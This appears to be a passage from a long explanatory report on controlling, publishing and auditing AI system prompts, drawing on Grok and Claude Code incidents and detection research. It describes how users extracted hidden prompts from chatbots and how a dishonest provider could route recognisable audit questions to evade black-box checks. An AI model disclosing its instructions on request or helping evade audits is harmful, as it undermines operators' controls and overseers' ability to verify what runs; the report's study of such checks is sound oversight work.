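This method can miss some changes. If the software pasted the old instruction into the thread itself, the placeholder would replace both, and the fingerprint would stay the same. If Colin Fraser was right that the May 2025 instruction went to a second model that analysed posts for Grok, the fingerprint of Grok's own prompt would not have changed either. The operator would need to fingerprint the prompt of each model in the chain immediately before the model receives it. People who can edit the prompt should not be able to add fingerprints to the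 approved list, or they could approve their own changes.

A fingerprint shows only that the text changed. The operator needs a record of the full effective prompts to see what it changed to and to run ablations later. Storing them is cheap, since a bot that writes 100,000 replies a day with 20-kilobyte prompts adds 2 gigabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger problem because the record contains whatever users wrote, though this matters less for a bot that answers public posts than for an assistant that reads private files. An operator could keep every fingerprint but delete the full prompts after a few weeks, except those needed to investigate an incident.

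### Which controls fit which failures

| Control | Incidents where it could have helped most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review that the software enforces | February and May 2025 | A tired reviewer can approve a bad line |
| Restricted permissions | May 2025 | Somebody still needs emergency access |
| A record of each effective prompt, with fingerprints | May and July 2025 | It shows a change, not whether the change does harm |
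| Tests of the assembled system | July 2025 and April 2026 | They find only the behaviour they measure |
| Gradual release | July 2025 and April 2026 | Small or rare faults take a long time to appear |
| Monitoring of live replies | May and July 2025 | Some users receive bad replies first |
| Rollback | All four | Someone has to identify the change to undo |

Enforced review means the software refuses to publish a prompt until a second person approves it. This would probably have prevented the May edit, unless whoever made it could also turn off the requirement. The form of the review would have mattered more for the February edit. If xAI had shown reviewers every changed line of the prompt separately from other code, someone would have been more likely to notice a sentence protecting the company's owner by name.

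Testing would have caught some of these changes more easily than others. An automatic script that asked the live bot a dozen ordinary questions every hour, about baseball or television for example, would very likely have exposed the May edit. The February line affected few subjects, so a test would have needed a question about misinformation on X. The Claude Code line was even harder to catch, since Anthropic saw the drop in only one of a larger set of evaluations.

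Gradual release works well for catching conspicuous faults. Suppose a new prompt makes Quill insult people in 12 percent of its 100,000 daily replies, or about 500 times an hour. If the operator first tries the prompt on 1 percent of replies, Quill will write about 5 insults an hour, and a person reading those replies would notice within the hour. A 3-point fall in the quality of code takes longer to detect. It requires roughly 1,400 attempts per version, so a trial at 1,000 replies a day would need about a day and a half, assuming that someone had a reliable way to score every reply.

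Rollback depends on the other controls, because staff have to know which change to reverse. In July 2025 xAI eventually stopped the replies by switching off the bot, which didn't require knowing the cause. If its staff had connected the behaviour with the previous night's update, they could have restored the older code and kept the bot running.

### What the companies promised and what followed

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

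The July incident was the first serious public test of the round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised in May, and the result was poor. Grok wrote obscenities to Polish users overnight, California time, when the team should have been on duty. xAI says it observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July. Even if staff noticed them just before noon, they took more than three hours to switch off the bot. In its statement, xAI says that technical staff monitor the bot but doesn't mention the promised team. The team may not have existed yet, or it may not have been reading replies in Polish.

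The July incident is weaker evidence about the promised checks on employees, because xAI says nobody edited the prompt. The checks could have worked perfectly and still missed instructions that came from old code. After that incident, xAI announced further measures, including "additional observability systems and pre-release processes", and said it had rebuilt the bot's software. It has not described these changes in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they include a record of the prompts actually in effect.

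Anthropic's promises of April 2026 were more specific:

- It would run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It would continue its ablations of individual lines.
- It had built new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Any change that might trade away intelligence would get a soak period, in which the change runs for a while before wider release, as well as more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
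- More of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code.

The company also wrote guidance to keep changes meant for one model from reaching others. It put this guidance in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on a project. Because a model can overlook such instructions, a technical rule that blocked changes not targeted at a specific model would be a stronger safeguard.

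Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has followed through on some of its promises. Its later decision to shorten the system prompt only for newer models fits the promise to treat models separately, and the new evaluations that Cat Wu described to Willison fit the promise of broader tests. However, this evidence all comes from Anthropic and does not show whether the company has used the soak periods or gradual rollouts.

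Anthropic later tested whether its automated code reviewer could catch the March bug by running it on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but did not find it with Opus 4.6. Because this test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would catch new bugs or raise false alarms.

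### What the controls cost in speed

Each of these controls delays a change, and operators value prompt edits largely because they are fast, as in the emergency repairs to GPT-4o and Grok 4.

A short review adds little harm even in an emergency. If Quill is posting 500 insults an hour, waiting ten minutes for a colleague to approve the fix allows about 83 more, while a four-day trial would allow 48,000. The same four-day delay would do almost no harm if the edit only made Quill's answers shorter. It therefore makes sense to require a second person's approval for every edit but reserve long trials for edits that can wait.

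Restoring wording that the bot has recently used safely is less risky than writing a new sentence under pressure, although the old wording could behave differently if the model has changed since. New sentences written under pressure have a poor record at xAI. The death-penalty line failed on small variations of the question. Somebody added the instruction about Musk and Trump to fix bad publicity, but it caused a good deal more. The line telling Grok 4 to avoid searching the web on questions about its identity also needed revision, and xAI later appended the words "even when asked", according to Willison.

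Loosely controlled edits become more dangerous as companies put more of their safeguards in the prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) says the company supplements safety training with a system prompt that provides "additional mitigations" for many of the undesirable behaviours it tests for. Someone who hurriedly rewrites such a prompt to fix an embarrassing answer could accidentally delete a safeguard. Companies could limit this risk by letting emergency edits go live after a quick approval but expire after a few days unless they pass the same tests as any other change.

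## Publishing system prompts and checking what was published

Outsiders can't inspect a company's reviews or logs, but they can read its system prompts if it publishes them. xAI began publishing its prompts after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, and Anthropic was already publishing those for its Claude apps. Investigators have gotten exact wording and dates from published prompts. But these prompts have also led people to suspect the wrong line, because the text a company publishes can differ from the text its model receives.

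### xAI's repository

On 15 May 2025 xAI opened a GitHub repository called grok-prompts and said it would publish Grok's system prompts there from then on, according to techyes. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) lists the prompts in the first release, which covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" function on X, and the bot that replies to posts. By November xAI had added prompts for Grok 4, as well as the short texts it places before a developer's instructions in the API, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

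GitHub records the date and wording of each saved change, called a commit. The first release was a single commit, so it gave no history of the prompts before that day. A commenter in isaacfrond's discussion *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* noted that five days later xAI had made no further commits, and added that a public repository doesn't guarantee that the company uses the same text in its product.

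By July the repository had a history that people could use. Neumann and colleagues reproduce these changes to the prompt for the "Ask Grok" function:

| Commit date, July 2025 | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (late on 8 July in California) | The line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims | – |
| 12 | – | "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
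| 15 | A passage that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and allowed vulgarity | The line requiring independent analysis |

Press reports said the permission to be politically incorrect returned on 15 July, but it was back in this file on 12 July. xAI keeps several prompt files, so someone who follows only one can misdate a change on another surface.

The repository also supplied the text for two of the outside experiments on Grok, by The New York Times and by Kröger and Barkett.

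### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it promised to log changes to them. The archive goes back to a Claude 3 prompt from July 2024, according to Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. By November 2025, the archive listed three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A dated archive can show when a policy changed. Neumann and colleagues used one to trace Claude's instructions on fiction with sexual or violent themes. The prompts first permitted such writing within limits, but within months they prohibited graphic examples entirely. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a line telling Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that they needn't apologise to people who were needlessly rude to them. If users had complained that week that Claude had become curt, an investigator could have tested that line and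 compared its date with the complaints.

Anthropic posts the archive as a web page, which makes two versions awkward to compare. Willison had Claude Code split the page into separate files with invented commit dates so that GitHub would display the differences line by line. He then used those differences to write notes on the changes between the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 prompts.

The archive would not have helped anyone investigate the April 2026 length limit, because that limit was in Claude Code, a separate product that the archive doesn't cover.

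### Who publishes prompts in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight of them in November 2025 and found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products. He didn't say why he left out xAI, whose repository was still public, but perhaps he meant that it was no longer current. On the company's GitHub page in September 2026, SpaceXAI listed grok-prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, although it had updated other repositories that September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an automatically compiled profile, describes the repository as "actively updated" but lists the last commit as six months old on the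 same page.

xAI has very likely changed a prompt since November 2025. It has released at least one newer model since then, Grok 4.3, and in July 2025 it edited a single prompt three times in a week. Anthropic therefore appears to be the only major company that still publishes current prompts for its chatbot.

Companies are more open about programming tools. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe both have public source code that includes their prompts. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its own tool, Grok Build, after users discovered that it was uploading their files to the company's cloud storage (The Decoder, *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*). The released code includes the part that assembles the text sent to the model, according to *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* (2026). Similar code for the bot on X would have been very useful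 in July 2025, because xAI blamed that month's failure on a code update. But xAI published Grok Build as a single commit, without its earlier history.

A company can also keep its prompts unpublished but not guard them closely. When Willison asked ChatGPT for the instructions behind its study mode, several different requests produced the same text.

### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

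The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies had never appeared in its repository. Willison pointed this out on 12 July 2025 and concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand. He urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Automatic updates would prevent staff from forgetting to publish a change, but they might not have exposed the lines that xAI blamed. xAI said that an update to other code added those lines to the prompt. If the automatic process had copied only the prompt file, it would have missed eleven lines that the model received. To include them, the process would have to publish the fixed instructions after the software had assembled them, which is also the text that an operator needs to fingerprint.

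Even an accurate file can leave out much of what the model receives:

| Missing text | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of tools | Anthropic's archive omits them, according to Future of Life Institute, which cites Willison |
| Instructions added during a conversation | Codex adds further prompts at the end of a turn when the user has set it a goal |
| The company's own text in an API | GPT-5 receives at least the current date |
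| Prompts for other products | Anthropic's archive does not cover Claude Code |
| Experiments | An operator could try a new line on 1 percent of users without changing the public file |
| Retrieved posts and pages | They differ from one reply to the next |

The hidden text in GPT-5's API may also affect its style. A user named Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be the full text, which set the default "oververbosity" of answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity without mentioning a number, and the reply was about 3 out of 10, which is fairly good evidence that Hughes's text was genuine. A developer whose application suddenly began giving shorter answers would have reason to suspect that setting, but OpenAI had not documented it.

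xAI's repository is better than Anthropic's archive in one respect, because it includes the text that xAI adds in its API.

### Comparing a published prompt with an extracted one

The simplest check is to extract the prompt from the live chatbot and compare it with the published copy. But a match is weaker evidence once the text is on the web, because the chatbot can find it with a search, as Grok 4 Heavy may have done, or a later model can learn it in training.

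A mismatch between the prompt a chatbot recites and the published copy is more useful than a match. If several people word their requests differently, with search turned off, and all get the same extra line, the chatbot probably didn't take that line from the published copy. Users exposed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump in roughly this way in February 2025, before xAI had published its system prompts.

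### Testing the answers instead

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prompt Detective, a test that compares a chatbot's answers with those that a known prompt produces. Kröger and Barkett later adapted it to detect ideological changes. To check a published prompt, an auditor would ask the live chatbot a set of questions, several times each, then put the same questions to the same model through the API, using the published prompt. Repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two batches would show whether the original batches differ by more than chance.

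Suppose 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones. That is 1.2 percent, below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the test reports that the prompts differ. If 300 did, it would report "insufficient evidence", since it never reports that two prompts match.

In Kröger and Barkett's trials, only the prompt differed. A live chatbot may also have web search, stored facts about the user, a different temperature or a newer version of the model, and some of these would probably affect the test result too. An auditor who got a positive result would have to rule them out before concluding that the company had published the wrong prompt.

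Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, describe a method that tolerates such differences better. They wanted to help companies find out whether a competitor was using a stolen prompt, possibly on another model. Their method calculates a gap for each question:

> gap = similarity between the suspect's answers and the original's − similarity between an unrelated prompt's answers and the original's

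The subtraction is necessary because any two prompts will produce similar answers to a factual question. If the gap is above zero, the question counts as a vote that the prompt was copied, and the majority decides. To use this method on a published prompt, an auditor would treat the published text as the original and the live chatbot's prompt as the suspected copy.

The tests of the method covered four models and eight sets of 250 questions, with 288,000 answers in total. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen gap for a copied prompt is larger than one for an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different models. The method did no better than guessing in 11 of 128 combinations of models and question sets, though five of these involved a question set that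 had loaded incorrectly.

The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The prompt explained 42.9 percent of the variation in answers to mathematical word problems, but only 1.7 percent for general knowledge questions, most of which have one accepted answer. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on general knowledge from 0.878 to 0.980 by selecting the questions whose answers differed most between the original and unrelated prompts.

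They estimate that 25 questions are enough to detect a copy more than 99.9 percent of the time. This follows from an average success rate of 78.6 percent per question, if the questions are independent. But the average covers both easy and hard combinations. For combinations where the method is no better than guessing on each question, a majority vote over 25 questions doesn't help.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can make the method fail when the answers are short. The researchers asked Claude to judge whether one sentence followed from another, a task on which the method had scored 0.978. When they preceded the copied prompt with an instruction to use a formal academic tone, the score fell to 0.547. On general knowledge questions, the same instruction made almost no difference.

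The method's tolerance for changes to the prompt is the bigger problem when checking a published prompt. Its scores stayed at 0.889 or higher when another model completely rewrote the copied prompt. On general knowledge questions, copies that imitated a poor extraction were easier to recognise (0.982) than careful paraphrases (0.886). A company could probably leave one damaging line out of its published prompt and still pass the check.

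An auditor can check whether a test would detect an unpublished line by adding that line to a copy of the published prompt and testing both versions. Suppose that the live prompt for Quill, the invented ferry bot, contains the unpublished line "Match the tone of the thread". Questions about sailing times won't reveal it, because the answers will be nearly the same with and without the line. The auditor should run both versions on hostile threads and check that the test distinguishes them. At the failure rates in the earlier ablation example, 400 replies from each version would be enough. If the live bot then insults people about as often as the version with the added line, the published prompt is probably missing something.

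### Monitoring and dishonest operators

Running a full comparison every day would be expensive, but an auditor could use a cheaper test to decide when one is needed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. They report that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the service reveals those probabilities, which public chatbots generally don't. The method in *You've Changed* (2025) needs only text. It compares linguistic features in samples collected at different times and can detect subtle instructions injected into the prompt.

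A monitor of this kind would make a repository's dates easier to check. If Grok's answers changed on a day with no commit in the repository, something unpublished had probably changed, although it might have been the model rather than the system prompt.

These methods assume that the company treats the auditor like any other user. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the system it claims to be running. The paper's own test is meant to be harder to evade. For each question, it ranks one answer from the service among several from a reference model. If the two systems are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The researchers tried this on models to which they had added a hidden system prompt. But the test is intended for models that anyone can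 download and run, and auditors can't run their own copies of current Grok or Claude models.

An outside auditor with access to the company's records could check more directly whether the published instructions are the ones in use. The company would publish fingerprints of its approved instructions, and the auditor would draw replies at random from the logs and check that the instructions behind each one matched a published fingerprint. If 1,000 replies all matched, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of replies used other text. A sample of that size would almost certainly include replies from an unpublished experiment run on 1 percent of replies.

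The company could still supply incomplete logs. To guard against this, the auditor could ask questions as an ordinary user, then demand the stored prompts used for those replies. No company in these cases seems to have published such an audit.

### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and popular online collections, and sorted the instructions into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its style and its safety rules. They then showed examples to 109 people and asked for their views on benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

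Sixty-eight percent definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21 percent wanted it in certain situations, such as when the task was sensitive (legal or medical advice, for example) or the AI refused a harmless request. The most popular times for disclosure were a person's first use of the system (60 percent), system updates (55 percent) and whenever the person looked in the settings (55 percent). So a company that published its prompt once and never updated it would not satisfy many of these users.

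They agreed less on what they wanted to see. The full prompt was the most popular format, at 27 percent, followed by a summary at 23 percent. Seventy-nine percent wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8 percent wanted to edit it without restrictions.

Most participants still wanted the prompts disclosed, even though they saw risks in it. Seventy-three percent agreed that publication could create security problems, 57 percent that people could misuse the prompts, and 40 percent that people could use them as political weapons.

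The sample was small, and 44 percent of the participants used AI at least daily, so the percentages may not apply to the general public. The survey also measured only what people said they wanted, so it can't show how many would read a prompt hundreds of lines long, or whether they would understand how it affects the answers.

### Arguments over publication

Babuschkin gave the basic argument for openness in February 2025, when he defended xAI's practice by saying that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". A user who knows that a chatbot has instructions about the media, for example, can allow for them when reading its answers. Publication might also deter bad edits. An employee may hesitate to write a line protecting the company's owner if everyone can read it, though this doesn't apply to changes that never reach the public file.

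Companies have several reasons to object. One is that someone who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them. Neumann and colleagues consider protecting safety measures a legitimate reason for secrecy. But a secret prompt offers weak protection if people can extract it, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 80 percent of extraction attempts against commercial systems succeeded. A company could reasonably withhold a few sensitive lines, such as those describing how it detects abuse, if it marked where it had removed them. Withholding instructions about politics or the company's owner would be harder to justify.

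Another objection is that competitors could copy published prompts. For a small company whose product is mostly a well-written prompt on someone else's model, publication could give away much of the business. Volcengine's article recommends xAI's prompts to developers as examples to learn from. The objection is weaker for xAI and Anthropic, whose models are much harder to copy than their prompts. xAI also published its prompts under a licence that permits reuse as long as modified versions stay open.

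These incidents best support the objection that publishing system prompts can give false reassurance. Without the repository, observers in July 2025 would have had less information, but they might also have been less confident in blaming the wrong line. Keeping prompts secret wouldn't solve this, because people would then rely on extracted text, which is even less certain. It would help more if developers stated which surface and model each published prompt was for, when it went live, and what it left out.

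### Disclosure rules

Governments have begun asking companies to disclose system prompts, though not always to the public. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to put the system prompt in a Model Report, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions (Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter, quoted by the Future of Life Institute). The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a company can comply without showing the prompt to its users.

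In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, but they may satisfy this requirement with specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

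Like a reader of xAI's repository, an agency that does receive a prompt needs evidence that the model it is buying runs on that text and that the vendor will report later changes.
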